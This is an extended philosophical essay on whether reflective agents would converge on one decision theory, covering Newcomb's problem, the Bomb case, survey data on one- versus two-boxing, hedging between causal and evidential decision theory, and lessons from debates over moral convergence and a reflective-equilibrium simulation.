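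Greene also supplies the definition of fairness that MacAskill found missing. In a fair problem, rewards and punishments do not essentially depend on which decision theory the agent uses. A world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake fails this condition. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning. For the same reason, Greene says, causalists should not complain that the predictor rewards irrationality as such.

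The idea is attractive because, if agents had the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, we would expect the most rational of them to do best. Greene draws support from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize if their answers matched. Pairs answering at random would win half the time, but most people say "heads" and so do much better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is a rational one, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

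A causalist can accept Greene's results and still hold that rationality is about acts. But the test suits someone choosing a decision procedure, and agents who expected the same problems and gave them the same weight could use it to reach agreement, though the procedure they agreed on might not be FDT. Schwarz points out that an engineer can also make agents more successful by changing what they want. For example, if the two suspects who must each confess or stay silent care equally about both sentences, CDT recommends silence, because it reduces their combined total from eight years to two when the partner is silent and from ten to eight when the partner confesses. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for any real agent would be mostly rules of thumb, since nobody has time to calculate by CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment.

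### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again. According to CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100. According to FDT, she should take Left.

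This description doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

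In that version, the updateless answer comes from comparing the expected losses of two policies. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she will almost never see one, and her expected loss under her prior is D/10²⁴ dollars. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and lose $100. The first policy is better unless D is more than 10²⁶.

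Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it. We can then judge a theory by how its followers do across all the cases that process produces, including those where no bomb appears.

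MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose an agent used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado is still the better choice by her prior. Demski replies that the prior should be used to rank policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "always eat avocado". This works for the sandwiches, because the best policy by the prior uses what the agent learns. But in Bomb, the best policy by the prior is to take Left even after seeing the bomb, which MacAskill finds unacceptable. Both sides accept the same probabilities and payoffs, but they disagree about whether to measure success from before the prediction or from the moment the agent sees the bomb.

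### Two principles in conflict

In a 2019 exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garfinkel described the dispute as a clash between two principles. Don't Make Things Worse, which resembles MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, rules out any decision that will definitely make things worse. No Self-Effacement rules out any criterion of rightness that implies that agents should not use it as their decision procedure. CDT satisfies only the first principle, while UDT violates the first but, according to its defenders, satisfies the second.

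Bensinger argued mainly that FDT gets agents more utility, so anyone who values anything more than her ritual for making decisions should prefer it. Garfinkel replied that causalists and their opponents calculate expected utility differently, so the argument is circular. Bensinger proposed comparing actual average utility instead. Garfinkel objected that someone who accepts a bad gamble and wins has still chosen badly. Averaging over many agents would remove the effect of luck but bring back the problem of which agents to compare.

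Bensinger also argued that Don't Make Things Worse undermines itself. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision rule would stop obeying the principle, because a general policy of obeying it makes things worse. Garfinkel accepted this but thought it showed only that CDT is self-effacing. Many philosophers think utilitarianism could be true even if people would do more good by not reasoning as utilitarians, and the same might hold for CDT.

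Garfinkel illustrated the point with a variant of Bomb in which the predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if she expects the agent to open it, and a bomb if she does not. It might be rational to take a pill in advance that would make one open the box whatever it contained. But Garfinkel thought it deeply irrational to walk up to a visible bomb and set it off while badly wanting to live. A third participant doubted that our intuitions are so precise. To them, "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounded just as plausible, and that principle is about what sort of person to be. Garfinkel still found the principle about acts far more compelling, but did not know what either side could appeal to beyond intuition.

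The third participant compared the problem to voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and perhaps no criterion of rightness meets all our demands either. Transparent Newcomb shows that this is true of these two principles. Don't Make Things Worse requires an agent who sees the million to take both boxes. But before the prediction, CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend that she adopt a procedure that takes only one. A criterion could satisfy both principles only if it required her to refuse a free change of procedure worth almost a million dollars to her.

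In *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, Briggs treats an agent's possible future selves as voters and a decision theory as the rule for combining their votes. CDT, EDT and a newer rival, benchmark theory, each seem to go wrong in some cases, and Briggs argues that no decision rule can do everything we want. Arrow's result loses much of its force if voters can report how strongly they prefer each candidate, but Briggs's argument does not depend on excluding that information.

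Garfinkel didn't think such conflicts were a reason to stop believing there is a correct criterion. Someone might believe that a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out an evil long-term plan. When she notices the tension, she should drop one of these beliefs, not conclude that the politician doesn't exist. The third participant answered that we have no comparable reason to believe in a single correct criterion. Arrow's theorem doesn't settle this, because it leaves open whether some voting methods are better than others. Reflective agents could all follow a proof that the two principles conflict, but they would agree on a theory only if they also agreed on which principle to give up.

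## Why experts still disagree about Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised his problem in 1960, and people who heard it soon disagreed about the answer. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video by Yost and Mebius for the science channel Veritasium, quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer "perfectly clear and obvious". But Nozick added that people divide almost evenly over what it is, and many think the other half are being silly.

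Much of the early work favoured taking both boxes. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that two-boxing is rational even though two-boxers end up poorer. Some evidentialists then tried to avoid the conflict between EDT and two-boxing. Ellery Eells argued in 1981 that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so EDT also tells her to take both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT in the 1960s, argued in 1993 that Newcomb's problem isn't a genuine decision.

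CDT later came under pressure in its turn. Andy Egan published apparent counterexamples to it in 2007, and Arif Ahmed added more in 2013 and 2014, while updateless theories were taking shape on LessWrong. The headline of EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision* (2016) was premature. EPFL, a Swiss university, was announcing that a journal had accepted a professor's game-theoretic analysis, but philosophers went on disagreeing. In 2024 Brian Weatherson was still contributing to the argument about riches, with a paper called *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*

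### What the surveys found

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed professional philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the 2020 figures for all respondents, and the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks them down by speciality. Another post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, collects figures from the 2009 survey and from a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers. The table's last column leaves out respondents who did not pick a side.

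| Group | People | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 70% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 10% |

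PhilPapers warns against directly comparing its 2009 and 2020 surveys, and it would be a mistake to read them as a trend. The 2009 faculty sample came from 99 departments, most of them leading ones in English-speaking countries, while the 2020 survey covered a much wider range. Respondents could endorse several answers in 2020 but not in 2009. The 2009 percentages also count people who didn't know the problem, including more than half of the undergraduates, while the 2020 percentages leave out 714 people who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it.

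Comparing the 2009 survey only with 2020 respondents from similar departments avoids some of these difficulties. Of the 22 decision theorists in that 2020 group, 73% chose two boxes and 23% chose one. With so few people, a single change of mind moves the result by almost five percentage points, so the apparent shift towards two-boxing since 2009 may not reflect a real change. It is safer to conclude that in both years specialists favoured two boxes by a much wider margin than philosophers in general did.

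The wording was also very brief: "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it. The question did not specify the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, or whether respondents should report the theory they thought correct or what they would do with a million dollars at stake.

### Why specialists lean towards two boxes

In the 2009 survey, support for two-boxing rises from undergraduates to faculty to specialists. If two-boxing is correct, this may be because study leads people to it. But the survey did not follow individuals over time, and the same pattern would appear if students who already favored two-boxing were more likely to become decision theorists, or if students picked up the view from their teachers.

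LessWrong readers who picked a side favoured one-boxing by about nine to one. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that almost every post about decision theory on the site had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Its author, a one-boxer, suspected that readers' opinions would shift if academic decision theorists argued for two-boxing there. Commenters added that Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had argued forcefully for one-boxing, and that people who liked such views were more likely to stay.

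So inherited opinion probably explains part of both majorities, though perhaps not equally. Academic decision theorists read good arguments for both answers, which should make them rely less on their teachers' opinions. LessWrong readers often think about computer programs that can inspect one another's code, where one program really can see another's choice in advance. The post's author guessed that new graduate students who read the computer science literature on such programs would move towards one-boxing, but not far enough to match LessWrong.

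We can learn little from the 2020 figures for other specialities. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found only two fields that favoured one box: aesthetics, with 14 respondents, and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, with 17. Its author, who thinks decision theorists are badly wrong about Newcomb's problem, guessed that people in these fields had absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments. If so, we would expect the 13 philosophers of gender, race and sexuality to favour one box too, but they chose two boxes by 54% to 23%. The author admits that one lively email thread could produce a result like that.

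People without philosophical training don't consistently favor one choice either. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem chose one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two more recent experiments, in which a machine predicts whether a game-show contestant will refuse $1,000. In the first experiment, 85% of 99 participants chose the equivalent of one box. In the second, 66% of 92 chose the equivalent of two.

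The researchers had made three changes. They added a sentence saying that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects before the show, they recruited through a different website, and they asked participants about all four possible outcomes, whereas they had asked the first group only about the two in which the machine is right. The researchers suspect that the added questions mattered most, because thinking about a wrong prediction reminds people that the money is already either there or not. Both experiments excluded more than two-thirds of the original participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the percentages may not represent the wider public.

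The second experiment also showed that people can two-box without thinking like causal decision theorists. Causalists usually say they would be glad to learn they had one-boxed, since they would then probably be rich, but that this is no reason to one-box. When the researchers asked participants to imagine forgetting their choice, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn they had two-boxed.

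### Why the disagreement has lasted

No experiment can settle the dispute, since both sides already agree about what would happen if people played Newcomb's problem for real money. Mathematicians often settle disputes without experiments, but decision theorists lack premises that both sides accept and that are strong enough to decide the case.

When they look for such premises, their intuitions conflict. One argument for two-boxing, which goes back to Nozick, is that if the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. She therefore knows what a better-informed version of herself would choose, and it seems perverse to choose anything else.

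One of Ahmed's cases supports the other side. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet that the past and the laws determine her to keep it down.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

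The agent can't change the past or the laws of nature, and raising her arm is $9 better whether or not the proposition is true, so standard CDT tells her to raise it. But if she does, the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she keeps her arm down, it is true and she wins $1. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (2023), agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down, yet also thinks that many versions of Newcomb's problem support CDT. The conflict can therefore arise within one philosopher's views as well as between rival schools.

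The numbers in an example also affect which intuition feels stronger. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) presents a version in which the predictor is right only 51% of the time and the guaranteed prize is $10,000. EDT still recommends leaving the $10,000, since one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing only $500,000. But when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, one-boxing feels more like throwing money away.

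Another explanation is that the two sides are answering different questions, one about how to act and the other about what sort of person to be or what program to write. This may explain much of the disagreement between LessWrong writers and academic philosophers, but not the dispute between CDT and EDT. Defenders of both theories can agree that the question is which act is rational for someone already facing the boxes, and still answer it differently.

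A related suggestion is that one-boxers identify with the algorithm they run and two-boxers with their physical bodies. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* provides some evidence against this. Of 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured a psychological view, on which a person's survival depends on her mind, and only 17% favoured a biological one. If the suggestion were right, we would expect more of them to be one-boxers.

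Rival theories have also multiplied, because philosophers who find a fault in CDT or EDT can revise that theory without adopting the other. Gallow begins with an agent who must travel to Aleppo or Damascus while Death waits in the city he predicted she would choose. If she goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there, and if she goes to Aleppo, the chance is 60%. CDT gives her unstable advice, because once she is confident of going to one city, the other looks safer.

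In Gallow's theory, the agent asks how much each choice would improve on the alternative, supposing that she makes it. If she goes to Aleppo, her chance of survival is 40% but would have been 60% in Damascus, so she has made things worse by 20 percentage points. If she goes to Damascus, her chance is 10% but would have been 90% in Aleppo, a loss of 80 points, so she should go to Aleppo. In Newcomb's problem, taking the guaranteed prize always improves things by the same amount, so under Gallow's theory she should still take both boxes.

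Kment combines EDT and CDT. The agent considers whether facts she cannot affect, such as the past and the laws of nature, already determine what she will do. Using V for the value that EDT assigns to an act and EU for the value that CDT assigns to it:

U(a) = P(determined) × V(a | determined) + P(not determined) × EU(a | not determined)

The two probabilities assume that the unaffected facts leave act a possible. If an agent is sure that these facts determine her choice, she follows EDT and one-boxes. If she is sure that they don't, she follows CDT and two-boxes. Two followers of Kment could therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about determinism, which evidence from physics might help settle.

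These theories could be a sign of progress. Gallow and Kment both take the case for CDT seriously, and both conclude that it is sometimes rational to choose an act that would turn out worse than another whatever the facts are that the choice doesn't affect. Causalists had defended two-boxing on the principle that choosing such an act is never rational. But agreeing that this principle has exceptions does not settle what they are, and each new theory adds another view that reflective agents could end up holding.

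### From human experts to idealised agents

Neither the experts' majority for two-boxing nor their failure to agree is strong evidence about where much better reasoning would lead. A few dozen specialists working for half a century are a poor sample of the idealised agents that arguments for convergence are about. The specialists have limited time, and many of the cases that now pose problems for CDT are less than twenty years old, whereas an idealised agent would have considered them all from the start. The views of 48 decision theorists are also not independent, since they learned from one another and read the same papers.

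The causes of disagreement are more informative than the percentages. If a few comprehension questions can change what people choose, part of the public's disagreement probably comes from misunderstanding or inattention, which reflection should remove. Specialists understand the case and can state each other's arguments, so their disagreement more likely comes from different basic judgements. An ideal reasoner might find an argument that undermines one of those judgements, but greater intelligence does not guarantee that such an argument exists.

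### Acting alike without agreeing

Agents who never settle which theory is right might still make the same choices if they allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Nozick moved in this direction in 1993, proposing that causal and evidential reasoning both have real force and that an agent should give weight to each. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative uncertainty*, instead treats uncertainty about which norms are correct much like uncertainty about facts. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the value each theory assigns to the act, weighted by her confidence in that theory:

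W(a) = P(EDT) × V(a) + P(CDT) × EU(a)

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the transparent box holds $1,000. The prize that may be in the opaque box is either $1,000,000 or $2,000.

| | Possible prize of $1,000,000 | Possible prize of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of one box according to EDT | $979,000 | $960 |
| The same, weighted by 10% | $97,900 | $96 |
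| Advantage of two boxes according to CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The same, weighted by 90% | $900 | $900 |
| Choice | one box | two boxes |

This agent one-boxes whenever the possible prize is more than about ten times the guaranteed $1,000. At the standard payoffs, she would one-box even if her confidence in EDT were only a little above one in a thousand. Almost any causalist with some doubts would therefore one-box while still thinking that causal decision theory is probably right.

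Hedging of this kind could explain the LessWrong majority, but the evidence is against it. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* polled readers about their confidence, and most said they were at least 99% sure of one-boxing, so they do not seem to have been two-boxers who were hedging.

Several arguments support hedging between decision theories. In one, an agent is about to make a Newcomb choice on which several lives depend when a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000. According to its cover, the book contains a proof of the correct decision theory that will convince everyone. Reading it costs $5, and refusing to pay would seem reckless. Yet EDT ranks paying and then one-boxing below just one-boxing, and CDT does the same for two-boxing. Only a standard that accounts for the agent's doubts about which theory is correct can favor paying.

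MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give this example in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), where they also argue that intuitions depend on the stakes. If the transparent box contains only a stick of gum and the opaque one may contain a million doses of a life-saving drug, one-boxing seems right. If both may contain a million doses and, according to evidential decision theory (EDT), one-boxing would gain the agent only some gum, two-boxing seems right. In an experiment they ran with others, people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT.

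Hedging between EDT and CDT requires putting them on a common scale. Moral theories are notoriously hard to compare like this because they disagree about what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, since EDT and CDT can value every outcome identically and differ only about which probabilities to use.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. In its central case, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected one-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected number of lives saved under EDT is 9.9 for one-boxing and 1.1 for two-boxing, so EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours two-boxing by one.

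An agent with only 1% confidence in EDT would two-box on these figures, since 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 is less than 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. She would one-box if EDT's stakes were more than 11.25 times as large. MacAskill and colleagues add other agents who face similar choices and reason in similar ways. Her one-boxing is evidence that they will too, and that more lives will be saved elsewhere. EDT counts those lives, but CDT ignores them because her choice doesn't cause the others to do anything.

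The correlation can be very weak. Suppose her one-boxing raises the probability that each of the others one-boxes by one percentage point. Each then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's side, and about 1,025 of them are enough to reach the required total. MacAskill and colleagues consider this small compared with the 10¹⁶ people who, on one estimate, could live on Earth in the future. They extend the argument to FDT, which also accounts for such correlations.

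If the wager succeeds, altruists with very different confidence in EDT will make the same choice, but they may still disagree about which decision theory is correct. The wager gives no reason to one-box to someone who cares only about her own welfare, because she gains nothing from lives saved elsewhere. For an altruist who expects most other agents to do the opposite of what she does, EDT itself recommends two-boxing. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many lives may be saved whether she takes one box or two, so the wager needs a principle for comparing infinite totals. The principle MacAskill and colleagues use conflicts with the plausible idea that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

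The wager also gives no reason to change course to anyone who has zero credence in EDT. A LessWrong post, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives*…, defends that position using a case called XOR Blackmail. A reliable predictor writes to a homeowner who may have a costly termite infestation and demands $1,000. She knows that the predictor sends such a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT tells her to pay, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The post treats this verdict as a refutation of EDT. A commenter replied that under such a strict test, perhaps no decision theory would deserve any credence.

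Hedging also does not always favor EDT. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, had used the same general approach to produce new arguments for preferring CDT. The result depends on how much is at stake according to each theory in the cases an agent considers, so agents who accept hedging could still disagree if they expected different numbers of correlated agents.

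The rule for hedging can itself take a causal or an evidential form, and probably an updateless one, according to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem*. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure which form of the rule is correct. She then needs a third theory to handle that doubt, a fourth to handle doubts about the third, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

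They also admit that an agent should give some credence to My Favourite Theory, the view that she should follow whichever decision theory she thinks is most likely correct. The agent with 90% confidence in CDT would then take both boxes, however large the possible prize. Another agent with the same beliefs, values and doubts would hedge between the theories and take only one box.

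## What the debate over moral convergence suggests

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about whether people who want different things would come to want the same things if they reasoned perfectly. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that there are facts about what people have reason to do only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also thought we could have some confidence that they would.

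Smith took most of his demanding standard for being "fully rational" from the philosopher Bernard Williams, as Sobel explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999). A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options adequately and making no mistakes about the means to her ends. Smith added that she must not suffer from depression or apathy, and that she must care whether her desires are coherent and justified. The standard does not specify what she should want; if it did, convergence would be true by definition.

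Smith argued that fully rational agents would share desires about what to do in given circumstances, and he counted an agent's tastes among her circumstances. This was his answer to an apparent counterexample, that no amount of reasoning will make everyone prefer beer to wine. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give her a reason to go there.

Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard, who also helped to formulate CDT. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it in any situation where he likes it, whereas he opposes cruelty even in situations where he would want to be cruel. Some people have ideals, for instance about how to dress, without thinking that everyone else must share them. Smith therefore needs all fully rational agents to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to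 share all their ideals.

Most decision theorists treat their theories more like ideals than tastes. A causalist who imagines having a strong inclination to one-box concludes that she would be about to make a mistake, not that she should then one-box. Smith's way of accommodating beer and wine drinkers would therefore not reconcile her with an evidentialist unless both became permissivists.

### Objections to Smith

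Smith argued that without convergence people could not really disagree about reasons, because each speaker would be talking about reasons relative to herself. Sobel replied that two people can discuss a third person's reasons. If those reasons depend on what the third person would want after ideal deliberation, the other two can be right or wrong about them, just as they can be right or wrong about how red wine affects the body.

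Smith also argued that desires an agent merely happens to have are too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel thinks this assumes what Smith needed to prove. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream could have been just as rational without liking it, but her liking it still gives her a reason to choose it. Smith's view also implies that nobody has a reason to avoid pain unless all rational agents converge, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* raises the related worry that if moral facts require unanimity, Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal is a problem for Smith.

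Smith argues that convergence is likely because moral arguments tend to produce agreement and have ended disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from bad arguments, religious authority, a shared upbringing, or the silence of people who could not object. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree. Even agreement among all living humans would not be enough, because if it were, we could make ourselves right by killing the dissenters.

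Smith (2024) has since given up this defence of convergence, calling it "a failure" in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. To explain why, Smith imagines two philosophers who are excellent reasoners, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, we would need to know what is desirable, but Smith had hoped to define what is desirable by what ideal reasoners agree on. Defining the correct decision theory as the one ideal reasoners would accept risks the same circularity. If a causalist and an evidentialist have both answered every objection to their own satisfaction, we can't say which is the better reasoner without already favouring one of their theories.

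Smith now argues from the nature of agency. We can rank parasites by how well they feed on their hosts, and Smith thinks being an agent similarly comes with a standard, which ranks agents by their capacities to know the world and satisfy their desires in it. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) defends two moral principles on this basis, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one. This standard may not help us choose a decision theory, because causalists and evidentialists already disagree about which agents in Newcomb's problem are good at satisfying their desires.

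### Starting from one's own values

Sharon Street accepts the divergence that Smith hoped to rule out. She is a constructivist who thinks that agents' reasons follow from the evaluations they start with, once they have worked out what those evaluations commit them to. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to morality, but Street thinks that valuing things commits an agent to almost nothing in particular. On her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun would have reason to do it, and would find no mistake however long he reflected.

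Caligula and a saint could hold the same decision theory even if Street is right. Sobel describes a weaker kind of convergence, in which rational agents agree about what each of them has reason to do. They would most likely reach this agreement by accepting the same general account of practical rationality, however much their desires differed. Agreement on a criterion of rightness for decisions would be convergence of this weaker kind. So someone can reject Smith's claim about desires and still expect reflective agents to agree about decision theory.

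The minimal account of rationality that Smith and Williams share doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. It requires agents to make no mistakes about means and ends, but causalists and evidentialists disagree about whether leaving the $1,000 behind counts as a means of getting the million.

### A simulation of reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the method of reflective equilibrium for rules of inference, and John Rawls applied it to ethics. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, the method allows several ways to reconcile them. Suppose a causalist considers Ahmed's case, in which CDT requires her to raise her arm although she feels sure she should keep it down. She can dismiss the feeling, set the case aside for later, replace CDT, or allow some exceptions to it.

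Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people who followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly might still disagree because they had different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a computer simulation to test whether a shared starting point would be enough to produce agreement.

Each run had ten agents who never communicated. A case consisted of five features, each either present (Y) or absent (N), which makes 32 possible cases. A principle consisted of a central case and a tolerance, and it covered every case that differed from the central one in no more than the tolerated share of features. With only four features, for example, a principle with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25 would cover YYYY and the four cases with a single N. Some cases also came with an intuition about whether the principle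 should cover them.

Agents considered one case at a time and followed their principle unless it conflicted with an intuition. When it did, they could change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. Some agents changed the central case at least 90% of the time, others changed the tolerance at least that often, and a third group chose among the four options at random. Agents never reversed an earlier classification, and they dropped any intuition that still caused a conflict when a postponed case came up again. These rules guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium of her own.

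Baumgaertner and Lassiter varied the agents' initial tolerance, the share of cases that came with intuitions (from 2% to 100%), and how much the agents had in common. They counted the different equilibria the ten agents reached. Five-feature cases allow 128 equilibria, not counting those that accept everything or nothing, so two agents who each reached one at random would match less than 1% of the time.

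When ten agents started with different principles and shared little else, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same principle diverged less, but they diverged further when they had intuitions about more cases. Agents who mostly changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who mostly changed their central case, because they had fewer changes to choose from.

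The agents did well only when they shared almost everything: the starting principle, the habits for resolving conflicts, the order of cases, the number of intuitions, and a ranking of which features mattered most. Even then they didn't always agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a pattern so that, for example, agents never had an intuition in favour of a case that lacked a certain feature. This helped only when agents had intuitions on no more than about 10% of cases, or roughly three of the 32.

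A four-feature example shows how agents with the same starting point can come to disagree. Two agents hold a principle with centre YYYN and tolerance 0.25, and both have the intuition that it should cover NYYY. The smallest change that would cover it moves the centre to either NYYN or YYYY, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. If each agent picks a different centre, they will disagree about YYNY, which differs from YYYY in one feature but from NYYN in three. Each further conflict between principle and intuition could also lead them to different principles.

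The simulation may exaggerate how far ideal reasoners would drift apart. To help each agent reach equilibrium, Baumgaertner and Lassiter stopped agents from reversing their verdicts, and they argue that a more realistic model would make equilibrium harder to reach. But this restriction also makes an early arbitrary choice permanent, whereas a reflective person could undo it. The reported runs also leave out the case where a single complete principle lies behind everyone's intuitions, which is what a believer in one correct theory would expect.

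Another formal model, by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, avoids the problem of order by giving agents access to all the relevant sentences from the start and letting them revise their commitments. The agents must still weigh how well a theory accounts for their commitments, how systematic it is, and how far it takes them from what they first believed. Two agents who weigh these differently could end up with different theories, even if neither has overlooked anything.

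Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked to one another would agree much sooner. Judges, for example, follow precedent, and philosophy teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most people accept. Such practices could explain why real communities agree more than the simulated agents did. If so, the theory a community settles on might depend on who spoke first or had the most influence.

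### Choosing how to reflect

Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever an idealised version of herself would value. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks which idealised version they mean. One version might have read every book, another might have spent a thousand years debating with copies of herself, and the two might not want the same things. Even two versions who had read the same books might want different things if they had read them in a different order.

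Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now regards that change as brainwashing, though after reading the novel she would think she had seen the truth. The example raises the question of whether her idealised self should read it.

An agent deciding how to reflect could use the method she currently trusts, but she may be torn between several, or trust one that she would reject if she knew more. She could instead use the method her idealised self would choose, but that is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. A method isn't justified just because it leads her to approve of it afterwards, since successful brainwashing would do that too. Carlsmith allows that many reasonable methods might lead to similar conclusions,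 and that even if they don't, they may agree in ruling some things out, such as a life devoted to eating bricks, which hardly any plausible idealised self would want.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is pessimistic about moral convergence for similar reasons. It compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together whichever way they went, so their closeness tells us little about how close they will be after a hundred miles. Better reasoning should remove disagreements caused by factual or logical errors. But if there are no objective moral facts, Forethought expects "free parameters" to remain. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had. They might also differ about how much weight to give their intuitions, or how far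 reflection should take them from their original views.

### How much carries over to decision theory

Most of these free parameters concern what to want, and decision theory takes an agent's ends as given. A hedonist, an altruist and Caligula can all follow CDT, or all follow EDT. Their values may affect what they do, as in the Evidentialist's Wager, but different desires are not in themselves evidence against convergence on a criterion. Decision theorists also have far fewer serious options than moral philosophers, and in the simulation having fewer options helped agents agree.

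As in the moral case, the view agents reach can depend on how they reflect. A student who first meets the twin prisoner's dilemma may become confident in EDT and later dismiss XOR Blackmail as a strange exception, while one who starts with XOR Blackmail may reject EDT and explain away her intuition about the twins. Agents who could consider every case at once could avoid this effect of order, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give their judgements about cases. Someone who gives such judgements no weight of their own, as DiGiovanni recommends, could end up with a different theory from someone who uses reflective equilibrium, even if both consider the same arguments.

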